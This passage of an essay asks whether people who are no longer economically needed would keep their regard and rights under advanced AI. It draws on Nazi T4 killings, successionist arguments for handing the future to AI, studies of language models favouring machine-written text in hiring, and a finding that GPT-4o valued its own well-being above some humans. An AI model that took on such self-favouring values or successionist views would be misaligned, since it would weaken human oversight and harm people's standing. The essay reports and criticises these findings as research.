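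The treatment of people with severe disabilities has improved since then, although most of them did not become more productive. In the early 1970s American schools still turned away about a million disabled children. Parents in Pennsylvania sued, the state agreed to educate their children, and in 1975 Congress required every state to educate disabled children. Some reformers argued that schooling would save money later, but the law also covered children who would never hold a job.

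### When a state killed people it considered useless

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a German book in favour of ending "life unworthy of life". Hoche called some patients "ballast existences" and complained about the cost of their care. Under the Nazis, this way of talking became ordinary. A school mathematics book had pupils calculate how many houses the state could build for the price of an asylum. A poster told readers that one patient cost 60,000 Reichsmarks over a lifetime and that this was their money.

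Nazi Germany began killing disabled children in 1939. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff of the programme now called T4 gassed 70,273 adult patients, by their own count, in six killing centres. An official at one of the centres calculated that these deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. The programme used questionnaires to record what work each patient could do. Historians who examined thousands of surviving patient files found that patients who worked well in the asylum were much more likely to live.

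The Nazis killed patients in the T4 programme partly to save money, but also to remove what they considered inferior heredity. They killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work. During the war, the regime also murdered millions of people whose labour it badly needed. Being useful sometimes saved a patient from T4, but it did not reliably protect people from those who already thought their group should not exist.

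The organizers relied on secrecy. Hitler signed an authorization on his private notepaper and never made the killings legal. When a judge, Lothar Kreyssig, realized that his wards were disappearing, he filed a murder complaint, and the government forced him to retire. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon and asked what would happen to old people and badly wounded soldiers if the state could kill anyone unproductive. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, since T4 had already reached its original target. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and hunger until the end of the war, and perhaps 200,000 or more people died in all.

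The deaths in French asylums during the war are closer to the finance ministry example because they needed no such plan. In *L'Hécatombe des fous* (2007), the historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen estimates that about 45,000 patients died of hunger and its effects. Official rations were too small to live on, and patients, unlike most people, could not buy extra food illegally or get it from relatives in the country. She rejects the claim that the Vichy government meant to exterminate them. Officials had put them low on a long list of people who needed food. After doctors protested, the government raised patients' rations in December 1942, and fewer died.

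### Do values follow energy?

Drago and Laine also draw on Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), in which Morris argues that a society's values follow its way of capturing energy. He thinks societies compete, and those whose values suit their source of energy tend to win. By his estimates, people in the Roman Empire used about 30,000 kilocalories each a day, counting fuel and animals' feed as well as food, and people in the modern West use about 230,000. If he is right, all these cases are less reassuring, because concern for pensioners and disabled people might be only a habit of the industrial age that could fade under a different economy.

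The book includes replies from several critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects to the idea that an age has needs of its own. He thinks powerful groups promote the ideas that suit them, so we should ask whose needs an idea serves. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people happen to hold from what is really valuable. People who believe in equality think it is right, and they would have reason to doubt this if they became convinced that they believed it only because their society burned coal. Morris's theory fits broad averages better than particular places. Athens, for example, was a farming society that kept many slaves, yet it gave poor male citizens an equal vote.

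Oil states raise a further difficulty, because several Gulf monarchies use more energy per person than almost anywhere else but did not become democracies. Perhaps values depend less on how much energy people use than on whose work the economy needs. In support of this reading, Michael Ross found in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008) that oil production keeps women out of the workforce, and argued that this reduces their political influence. Pippa Norris replied that religious and cultural traditions explain women's position better. If Ross is right, people who don't work find it harder to organize, so people could lose political influence in a society where few have jobs.

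### What protected people

People's usefulness is a poor guide to how they were treated. The disabled American children who gained a right to schooling in 1975 were no more productive than many of the patients T4 killed. Both groups cost the public money, and both had relatives who loved them. But the American parents could go to court, speak to reporters and vote, and the state obeyed the judges. German parents could do little more than write letters or try to bring their children home.

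Family ties still saved some people. The historian Götz Aly argues that T4 was less likely to kill patients whose relatives visited and asked about them. But family ties are less dependable when people are desperate. In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), the economist Edward Miguel studied 67 villages in rural Tanzania. Villagers murdered about twice as many supposed witches in years of drought or flood as in other years. Nearly all the victims were old women, and the killers were usually relatives. This suggests that wealth protects people too, because a family with enough food has less reason to see a grandmother as a burden. But wealth alone is not enough, since Germany was one of the richer countries in the world when T4 began in 1939.

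Votes seem to have done more to protect people such as the Highland tenants and the Civil War veterans. A small minority also needs the majority to care about it, and the people Sweden sterilized lacked that support. The right to vote does little good if nobody enforces it. Louisiana removed nearly all Black people from its voting rolls even though they made up almost half of its population.

These cases are too few and too varied to prove what caused the outcomes. Still, they suggest that people who are no longer useful can still be cared for if they keep political power and legal protection. Proponents of the intelligence curse argument accept much of this, but they fear that people would lose their political power along with their usefulness.

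### When nearly everyone is unneeded

None of these groups lived in a society where almost nobody was needed. Like the retired bus driver, those who fared well could rely on people the economy still needed. Even Gulf citizens depend on foreign workers and the foreign customers who buy the oil.

The nearest ancient parallel may be the city of Rome, where slaves did much of the work that free citizens might otherwise have done. Under Augustus, the state gave free grain to about 200,000 male citizens. The emperors soon took away the citizens' remaining say in elections, but the grain continued for centuries, which is mildly encouraging. But many of the citizens still worked, and the emperors feared riots in the capital. The slaves, on whom the economy depended, had no right to the grain.

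A society in which nobody was needed might have some advantages over all of these. Those in power would have unneeded children and friends too, so they might find it harder to despise people for being unneeded. Most voters would also be unneeded, and society would probably be much richer. But the children of those who owned the machines would inherit a fortune, and might feel they had little in common with people who had nothing.

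People who are no longer needed would also lose ways of resisting that earlier groups used. In the 1880s, tenants on the island of Skye refused to pay rent and drove off the officers who came to evict them. The government sent marines, and newspapers covered the confrontation. The tenants had some power because their landlords wanted the rent and because officials had to consider how the public would react if marines fired on Scottish farmers. A government that policed with machines would have to worry about the public's reaction only if the public could act on it.

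## How a lower regard for people could spread and become fixed

Binding and Hoche's book on "life unworthy of life" appeared nineteen years before the German state began killing disabled children. A belief that people in general don't matter would also have to spread before anyone acted on it, and it would do lasting harm only if something then made it hard to reverse.

### Why replacement could be an attractive idea

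The psychological experiments suggest that machines might slightly lower people's regard for each other without their noticing. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks some people will also have a motive to embrace the idea that humanity is replaceable. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) examines why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. Memetics treats ideas as things that copy themselves from one mind to another, and an idea can spread because it relieves discomfort.

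An engineer may believe that advanced AI could end very badly, work to make it more capable, and still think of herself as a good person. To resolve this conflict, she could resign, decide that the risk is small, or tell herself that careful people like her should build it before careless ones do. She could also come to believe that whatever replaces humanity will be better, and so see her work as heroic. Kulveit considers this last response less common than the others but unsurprising.

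Kulveit describes four other discomforts, which people outside the industry may feel too. It is sad to think that machines will outdo us at the things we are proud of, and frightening to think about extinction. People don't want to end up on the losing side of history. And after technology has mostly made life better for centuries, it is hard to accept that the next technology might not. He expects the pressure to grow as human-level AI gets closer, and to be greatest among those who know the people building it.

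Distress has helped ruinous ideas to spread before. In 1856 the Xhosa people of southern Africa were losing land to the British and cattle to a lung disease. A teenage girl prophesied that the dead would rise with new herds if people killed the animals they had left. They killed about 400,000 animals, and some 40,000 people starved. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on culture, lists the conditions ideas need in order to evolve, which do not include being good for the people who hold them.

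### Arguments that are already lying around

Successionists can borrow arguments from causes that people already respect. Kulveit sorts these arguments into four groups. Some disparage humanity by dwelling on its cruelty or the damage it has done to other species. Faggella, for example, wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Others raise the status of machines, often by comparing a preference for humans to racism. A third group presents succession as inevitable, as when three AI entrepreneurs wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or leave it to others. The last group celebrates strength and conquest. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, adapted a passage from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

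Only the arguments that disparage humanity require thinking less of people. A person can believe that AI systems deserve rights, or that their rise is inevitable, and still be devoted to her neighbours. But someone who already accepts that machines will take over has a reason to find the disparaging arguments comforting, because the loss hurts less if she believes humanity was never worth much.

AI systems may help spread some of these ideas. In long conversations, a chatbot can adopt a persona with its own name and opinions, and users attached to it may defend it and share the prompts that produce it. Kulveit thinks this favours personas that claim to be conscious and talk of a partnership between humans and AI. AI companies, however, train their assistants to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He expects the combined effect to be a soft version of successionism, with more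 talk of AI rights than of replacing anyone, though he calls the overall effect unclear. He gives no figures for how many people such personas have persuaded.

### What the explanation cannot settle

A comforting belief can still be true. A surgeon would like to believe that her operations help people, but we would test that by comparing her patients with others, not by examining her motives. Kulveit recognizes this, and he explains in a separate appendix why he considers successionism false and dangerous. One reason is that defenders of succession often argue only that some future handover might be good, then act as if this supported the handover that current companies are likely to bring about.

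The method also applies to people on his own side. A researcher who warns that AI will kill everyone has the flattering role of being among the few who saw the danger. If she thinks disaster is nearly certain, she may also feel relieved that she can't be blamed for failing to prevent it. An illustrator who has lost her clients has an obvious reason to like Kant's view that a person's worth doesn't depend on skill.

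Some successionists apparently explain their opponents in the same way. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, summarized in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, David A. Price calls people who are untroubled by replacement "cheerful apocalyptics". In an excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes a feeling among such people that others have "a reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans. Once each camp attributes the other's views to a mind virus, neither has a reason to listen to the other.

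Researchers could test Kulveit's account. If it is right, successionism should be more common among people who both build AI and fear it than among equally knowledgeable people who don't build it, and it should spread as AI improves. Moravec's enthusiasm doesn't fit the account well, because he was writing about machine descendants decades before the current worries became widespread. He may simply have found the arguments convincing.

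### How many people would accept it?

The American public shows little support for building an AI successor to humans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought companies should not build superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or should never build it, and only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, about 70% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Neither result measures opinion on replacing humans, since people may oppose superhuman AI because they fear for their jobs, or welcome it as a servant. But if most people oppose building such AI, they are unlikely to want it to take over.

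AI developers may think differently. People often repeat online that 5 to 10% of developers would accept being replaced. The numbers match Andrew Critch's estimates, cited by Hendrycks, of how many would accept extinction because AI is fitter (5%) or morally superior (10%). Critch's estimates may well be the source, though the match could be a coincidence.

These numbers are very rough estimates. Hendrycks cites no survey for them, and "AI professionals" could mean a few thousand researchers or several hundred thousand programmers. The 5% and 10% groups also have different reasons, so the total is 15% if they don't overlap. Even if Critch had questioned 100 randomly chosen professionals and ten had agreed, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%. His estimate could be too high if researchers with unusual views are keener to discuss them with him, or too low if others keep quiet.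 Hendrycks mentions Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of things he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy".

How many people hold the view may matter less than who they are. Lanier thinks they are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". If he is right, public polls are reassuring about what voters would choose, but much less reassuring about what companies will build.

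### Machines that prefer machine-written text

A low regard for people could also become part of how institutions work without anyone adopting a philosophy. Companies increasingly use AI systems to sort job applicants, suppliers and products, and these systems have biases. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models are biased towards things that another language model has described. Kulveit contributed to this experiment as well as to the argument about culture and the essay, so the three are less independent than they may seem.

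The study used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described by a person and by five language models. The same five models then chose between the human's description and a model's. For products, they chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while human judges chose it only 36% of the time. People judged the texts of only two of the five models. For both, every model chose the machine-written product descriptions more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points.

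The comparison with human choices matters because the machine's text might simply be better written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, that this may partly explain the models' preference for GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers. Research assistants picked those abstracts 60% of the time, while most of the models picked them between 70% and 82% of the time. The researchers therefore called the result for papers inconclusive and the one for products clear. They compared the models' choices to a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product itself seem better. Both descriptions were of the same product, so there was no better product to notice, although the researchers acknowledged that the models might be noticing something people miss.

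Many of the choices depended only on the order of the options. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the published study and found that one model, when judging one rival's text, chose whichever product description came first 92% of the time. In the median run with the necessary records, order alone decided 40% of the items. The study's researchers had shown each pair in both orders, so this bias pulls the results towards 50% and hides preferences more than it creates them. For example, if a model takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will choose model-written text only 58% of the time overall.

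The models did not noticeably favour their own writing over other models'. Żatuchin estimates the extra preference for a model's own writing at 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6, and calculates that the data would almost certainly have shown a preference of five points. So the models seem to share a preference for AI writing, whichever model produced it. A job applicant who can't afford the chatbot the employer uses will still benefit from using any other, but someone who writes her own application can't escape the bias by applying to a firm that uses a different model.

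Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) found a less reassuring result when they simulated recruitment in 24 occupations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Applicants whose CVs were written by the same model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures that made it harder for the model to recognize its own style cut the bias by more than half. Żatuchin cites other research in which rewriting competing answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Much of the bias may therefore come from style, which is easier to fix than a settled preference for machines.

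All these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones could be better or worse. The experiments show a bias against human writing rather than against people as such, since a woman who is at a disadvantage when she writes her own letter gains an advantage if she asks a chatbot to write it. Laurito and colleagues worry that paying for that help could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market, and that people may one day have to compete with AI agents for the work itself.

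### What models imply that a life is worth

An AI system that allocates hospital beds or emergency aid would have to weigh people against each other more directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how models do this. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another, and looked for scores for the outcomes that would explain the choices. Larger models made more consistent choices, and their scores were more similar to each other.

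"Utility Engineering", a 2025 paper, calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of certain people. These values would be alarming if a system with real power held them.

The ten-to-one figure sounds more exact than it is. The researchers assumed that the value of saving *N* people takes the form

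*U = a × ln(N) + b*

where *a* shows how strongly the model responds to the number of people and *b* how much it favours the country. Suppose Japan's *b* is higher than America's by 0.23 and *a* is the same for both. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.26 American lives. If *a* is 0.1, the same small favouritism makes it worth ten. (These values are only illustrations.) A dramatic exchange rate can therefore mean that the model pays little attention to numbers, rather than that it despises anyone.

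Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent values shift a good deal with small changes in presentation. When they tested this kind of trade-off between nationalities, the apparent favouritism largely depended on forcing the model to pick a side. A person who had to choose between two strangers' lives hundreds of times might also show a pattern that she would reject if somebody pointed it out.

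Even so, a hospital that used such a model would be forcing it to choose. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found would make the favouritism harder to spot, because no single decision would look strange. They also showed that further training could bring a model's choices closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so the values can be changed if the people in charge look for them and want to change them.

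### When models learn from people who learned from models

Language models are trained on what people write, and people increasingly learn from language models. Suppose a model is trained on 100 articles about whether to rebuild schools in towns without employers, and 60 of them call rebuilding a waste of money. People who ask the model read that this is the usual view. Ten of the 40 writers who disagreed change their minds as a result, so the next model is trained on 70 articles that take that side. The consensus looks stronger, although nobody has learned anything new about schools.

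Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) call this possibility *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, a group can become confident of something false if people and the AI trust each other enough, because each treats its own views, repeated back by the other, as new evidence. Simulations in which language models played the users also supported the idea. In a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the researchers found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower.

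That timing is suggestive, but a new version can also attract different users or make people use it for different tasks. Ideas can become less varied for good reasons too, as when people stop believing a rumour. The study also measured variety in general, not views of human worth.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that such a loop can make a bias grow. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on the whole. People answered "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. An AI system trained on their answers classified the groups as sad about 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased. Interacting with other people did not amplify the bias in the same way. Judging faces is very different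 from deciding who deserves a school, though, and people may hold moral views more firmly than impressions of strangers' moods.

A feedback loop between chatbots and the people who use them would strengthen whatever views enter it. Today's commercial assistants mostly say that every human life matters, and Kulveit notes that they emphasize protecting humans. If people absorbed that view from their chatbots and wrote it into the next generation of training data, the loop would entrench a high regard for people. The loop would become dangerous if the companies' interests changed, or if the training data included millions of decisions by systems that quietly treated some people as not worth the cost.

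### From a small bias to a settled rule

A lower regard for people might spread through a delivery company's hiring. Every year 1,000 people apply for its office jobs, and an AI tool shortlists 200 of them. In the first year, half the applicants write their own letters and half use a chatbot, and the two groups are equally able. The tool is 25% more likely to pick an applicant with a machine-written letter, which is near the bottom of the range in the hiring simulations. The shortlist then has 111 chatbot users and 89 people who wrote their own letters, a difference nobody at the company would notice.

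Applicants share what worked, and the next year 800 of them use a chatbot. They take 167 of the 200 places on the shortlist, so the manager reading it sees about five machine-written letters for every one written by a person. She wrongly concludes that this is how good candidates write. The imbalance comes mostly from how many applicants used a chatbot, and partly from the screening tool's bias toward machine-written letters.

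The company that supplies the tool then trains a new version on past shortlists. If the new version copies the old bias and its language model adds the same bias again, chatbot users become 56% more likely to be shortlisted than people who write their own letters (1.25 × 1.25). After one more round, they are 95% more likely. At that point, about 23 of the 200 people still writing their own letters reach the shortlist, compared with 40 under equal treatment.

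The bias might shrink instead of compounding if the supplier trained the tool on how well employees did their jobs, because applicants who were hired despite writing their own letters had met a higher standard. But the company never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have worked, so it can't use its own records to correct the bias unless it deliberately interviews some people the tool turned down.

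By the fifth year, the recruiters who used to read letters have left. The company accepts applications only in a standard format that an applicant's AI agent fills in, because nearly everyone already applies that way. The earlier preference for a certain style of prose has become a requirement. To reverse it, the company would have to hire recruiters again and accept slower hiring than its competitors.

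So far the rule disadvantages only people who won't use AI. If the company also lets AI agents bid for the jobs, the rule disadvantages people in general. When a woman and an agent offer to keep the accounts equally well at the same price, the tool picks the agent because it favors machine-written offers. If the agent is far cheaper, she would lose anyway, so the bias matters most where people can still compete. After a few years, the board reads in a report that human applicants rarely succeed. This is true, but the directors may not realize that their own tool is part of the reason. Employees who join the company that year learn to hire a person only when nothing else is available.

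Each step would have been easy to prevent, but only if someone had suspected that something was wrong. The company could then have had every application rewritten in one style before scoring it, or interviewed twenty rejected applicants a year.

### Legal status for machines

The company's agents would be harder to remove if they could sign contracts and own money in their own right. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, discuss when such a status might be useful. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns, and they argue that the bundle can be split up. They don't ask whether an AI system is conscious or rational enough to be a person.

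Under maritime law, a court can "arrest" a ship that has done damage and sell it to pay the victims, even if its owner hides behind companies in another country. Leibo and colleagues apply this precedent to an imagined AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed somebody, a court could seize its money or halt its software. Their other example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017. The law recognizes it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who owe it care. A family might one day feel a similar duty to an AI that had learned from a grandmother's diaries and advised her descendants for decades.

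Giving AI systems some of the rights and responsibilities of personhood without the others removes the most obvious danger, that millions of copies could outvote everyone else. Courts could punish an AI system that has no vote. Leibo and colleagues still list dehumanization among the problems that can arise when people treat AI systems as persons.

A lower regard for people could spread and become fixed if new legal persons crowd out the people a law was meant to protect. The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 mainly to secure the rights of former slaves, and the Supreme Court later extended its protection to corporations. The legal scholar Adam Winkler reports in *We the Corporations* (2018) that by 1912 the court had heard 312 cases under the amendment on corporate rights and only 28 on the rights of African Americans. Courts had little attention left for the victims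 of segregation, though corporate personhood didn't cause segregation. AI agents with money and tireless lawyers could take up far more of a court's time than corporations did.

The theory may also weaken the basis for human rights. If nobody is a person by nature, and communities confer the status because it solves their problems, then people have it on the same terms as ships. A government that no longer needed its citizens might ask what problem their rights were solving. Leibo and colleagues could answer that "useful" here means useful for living together, and that few things help people live together better than a guarantee that nobody will lose their rights. That answer is good as long as the people who benefit from the guarantee help decide whether to keep it. The Universal Declaration and the Vatican both treat human worth as independent of any such decision.

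There is little evidence that giving legal status to nonhuman entities affects how people regard each other. Companies and ships have had some form of it for centuries, and hardly anyone thinks less of people as a result. An AI system that remembers personal details differs from a company or a ship, but Kim and McGill's experiments suggest that its apparent feelings would lower people's regard for each other, regardless of its legal status.

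### Laws that push the other way

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, and other American states have considered similar bills. A 2025 Ohio bill would also declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid people to marry them. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, recommends keeping the options open. Such bans are another attempt to fix values in advance, and they would be hard to defend if AI systems turned out to have experiences. They also leave employers free to prefer machines, so they wouldn't help the woman who lost the accounting job.

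Laws that require a human decision would help her more. California, for example, banned firing workers by AI alone in 2026, after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in October 2025. But a rule about firing doesn't protect someone a company never hires. EU data protection law covers more situations. It generally gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to face serious decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A delivery company in Europe might therefore break the law even if a manager signed every rejection.

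A law that requires a person to approve an AI system's decisions may change very little. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose job candidates with advice from an AI system that was biased by race. When the bias was severe, they followed the advice up to 90% of the time. A manager who has to approve 800 rejections in a morning would probably do no better. For the law to work, she needs time, the authority to disagree, and some knowledge of how the system goes wrong.

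New York City has tried to supply that knowledge by requiring employers, since 2023, to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18, though some of the others may not have used such tools or may have decided that the law didn't cover them. The audits measure differences by sex and race. They wouldn't reveal a preference for machine-written letters, because employers haven't been told to check for one.

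People can also sue. Derek Mobley accused Workday of discrimination after, he said, more than 100 employers using its software turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge let age discrimination claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. When hundreds of firms use the same tool, one bias can spread across all of them, but the people it harms can also sue a single company.

### Organized resistance

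Campaigners are trying to keep the issue from being settled by default. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark doesn't stop anybody from using AI, but it lets readers who care about human writing find such books, provided that authors use it honestly.

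Kulveit thinks people need better pro-human ideas more than slogans against machines. He warns against campaigns that depend on AI remaining incapable, since they would lose supporters with each new model, and against flatly denying that an AI system could ever matter morally. He suggests, among other things, letting humanity become much wiser before it considers any handover, and remembering that most parents want their children to inherit the future. He also hopes people will resist a comforting idea more easily once they know why it comforts them, though he calls this only a weak defence. It would do nothing about a hiring tool, which has no discomfort to relieve.

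## Whose values a future should express

Kulveit hopes that humanity will become much wiser before it considers any handover to machines. He assumes that it is acceptable for people to put humans first until then. Larry Page reportedly thought otherwise when he called Elon Musk a "specieist". If Page was right, wanting a human future is a prejudice, and a generation that stopped minding its own replacement would have made moral progress.

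### Singer's argument against speciesism

*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the word dates from the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it, and only a minority of ethicists explicitly defend speciesism.

Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, starts from the movements against racism and sexism. People differ in intelligence, strength and almost everything else, so he thinks the case for equality must rest on a moral rule that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. A racist who cares less about a toothache because the sufferer is Black breaks this rule, as does someone who cares less about an equally bad pain because the sufferer is a pig. Singer asks researchers who experiment on animals whether they would use an orphaned human baby with severe brain damage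 instead. An adult ape understands more of what is happening to it than the baby would, so a researcher who would use only the ape seems to have no reason except its species.

Singer's rule gives equal weight to equal interests, but it doesn't make all lives equal. A woman looking forward to her daughter's wedding loses something by dying that a mouse does not, and a machine that feels nothing has no interests to weigh. Singer's argument therefore doesn't support people like Verdon, who would welcome a successor for its intelligence alone. But if a machine can feel, the argument implies that ignoring its suffering just because it is a machine would be wrong.

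The philosopher Shelly Kagan questions the foundation of the rule. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he notes Singer's insistence that "pain is pain" and asks what the argument for it is. He thinks little besides intuition supports a moral line between beings that can feel and those that can't. A speciesist could then appeal to her own intuition that human pain matters more. Singer's defenders might reply that we should be more suspicious of an intuition that favours the people who have it.

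### "Which side are you on?"

Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans in a lecture at Princeton, where Singer taught. The Daily Princetonian described the lecture in *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), and a collection published after Williams's death includes it as *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams agrees that human beings have no special importance to the universe. He thinks nothing else has any either, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important. People who put humans first can therefore make the unsurprising claim that humans matter more *to us*, without claiming that humans matter most to the universe.

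A critic will want a better reason, since a racist can also say "he's one of us". Williams answers that racists seldom relied on that alone. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral. He thinks "it's a human being" needs no such support. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking anything more about them, and nobody needs to add that humans have language or write symphonies. Williams thinks his critics must give reasons too. If they say that self-awareness and rationality are what matter, he can ask why those properties count and being human doesn't. If they answer that we value those properties, he can reply that we also value humanity.

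Williams also attacks the *ideal observer*, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use as a model of impartial judgement. He argues that anyone who took on all the world's pain, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet to end it. Singer replied that his observer would count happiness as well as suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes this reply but sides with Williams, because he doubts that the pleasures would console anyone who felt all the pain. Grau may be right about how a human mind would cope, but a judge can compare two people's injuries fairly without feeling either, so the model may not need an observer who feels everything.

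Williams ends by imagining aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes conflict, so they intend to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters' appeal to loyalty to one's own species would be a moral one that we already understand.

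Williams then supposes that the aliens, still wise and fair-minded, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who reject all partiality to humans might have to agree. If they were reluctant, he argues, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

In the reply that Grau quotes, Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a well-informed and fair judge would see no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should accept it and overcome our tribal instinct.

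Singer's answer is consistent, and his condition is too demanding to justify handing the world to an AI merely because it was cleverer than us. But the people who had to disappear would find it hard to check whether the judge was right. Williams makes a good case that loyalty to humanity can be a moral reason. He admits that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism quite often have a point about how we treat animals, but he sets no limit on the harm that loyalty to humanity may do to others.

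People can also resist replacement without any special loyalty to their species. To use an example from Astral Codex Ten, Native Americans weren't racist if they didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, since they could defend their lives and land without claiming that their interests counted for more than the colonists'.

It is also unclear who counts as "us". The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks the example shows only that biochemistry doesn't matter. In his view, the everyday idea of a human being never depended on biochemistry, so the silicon half would still be human in the sense we care about. An idea that flexible might one day extend to machines that had grown up in families and shared people's lives, although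 Grau does not discuss such machines.

### What would make a non-human future good?

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked which AI systems we could be happy to leave the universe to even if they didn't do what we wanted. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his observation that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano distrusts this feeling because it comes from thinking of AI as a child, and he thinks a company is just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxy maximizing something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

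He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor would have to produce a future worth at least 90. He tentatively guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align it, but he thought further study could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%. An average of 25 could mean that one unaligned system in four would produce a future worth 100 and the others would produce nothing of value, or that every system would produce a future worth about 25, in which case none would be a good successor.

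Christiano separates two questions that people sympathetic to AI tend to confuse: whether an AI has experiences that matter morally, and whether it wants good things. If it can suffer, we should not mistreat it, whatever it wants. But he thinks a successor's desires matter far more than its experiences, because those desires would determine what happens to other stars and galaxies. He also warns that companies will be able to build machines that are very good at seeming sympathetic, so the systems that attract the most sympathy may not be the ones that deserve it.

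Opinions about unaligned AI also depend on what people imagine it will be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues, based partly on a Twitter poll, that many effective altruists expect little value from it because they picture a paperclip maximizer. Systems that learned from human writing might be less alien than that. If so, more of them could be good successors, although a system's ability to write movingly about kindness doesn't show that it is kind.

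In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also says he would be more willing to accept the successors if they were clearly separate individuals, because a large number of copies working together might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation. He hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity too. Almost any intelligent machine would study physics, since physics helps it achieve its goals. But music may be a side effect of how human brains work, and a developer who ruthlessly optimized a machine for one task might well remove it.

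In a 2024 series of essays on "otherness and control," the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pays more attention to how AI systems and people would treat each other. A woman who fills her own garden with paperclips is merely odd, but she would be a murderer if she killed the family next door for the metal in their house, even if she made something beautiful out of it. Liberal societies tolerate strange values by insisting that people respect each other's boundaries. Carlsmith wants humans to show AI systems some of the same decency, while recognizing that the systems may be dangerous.

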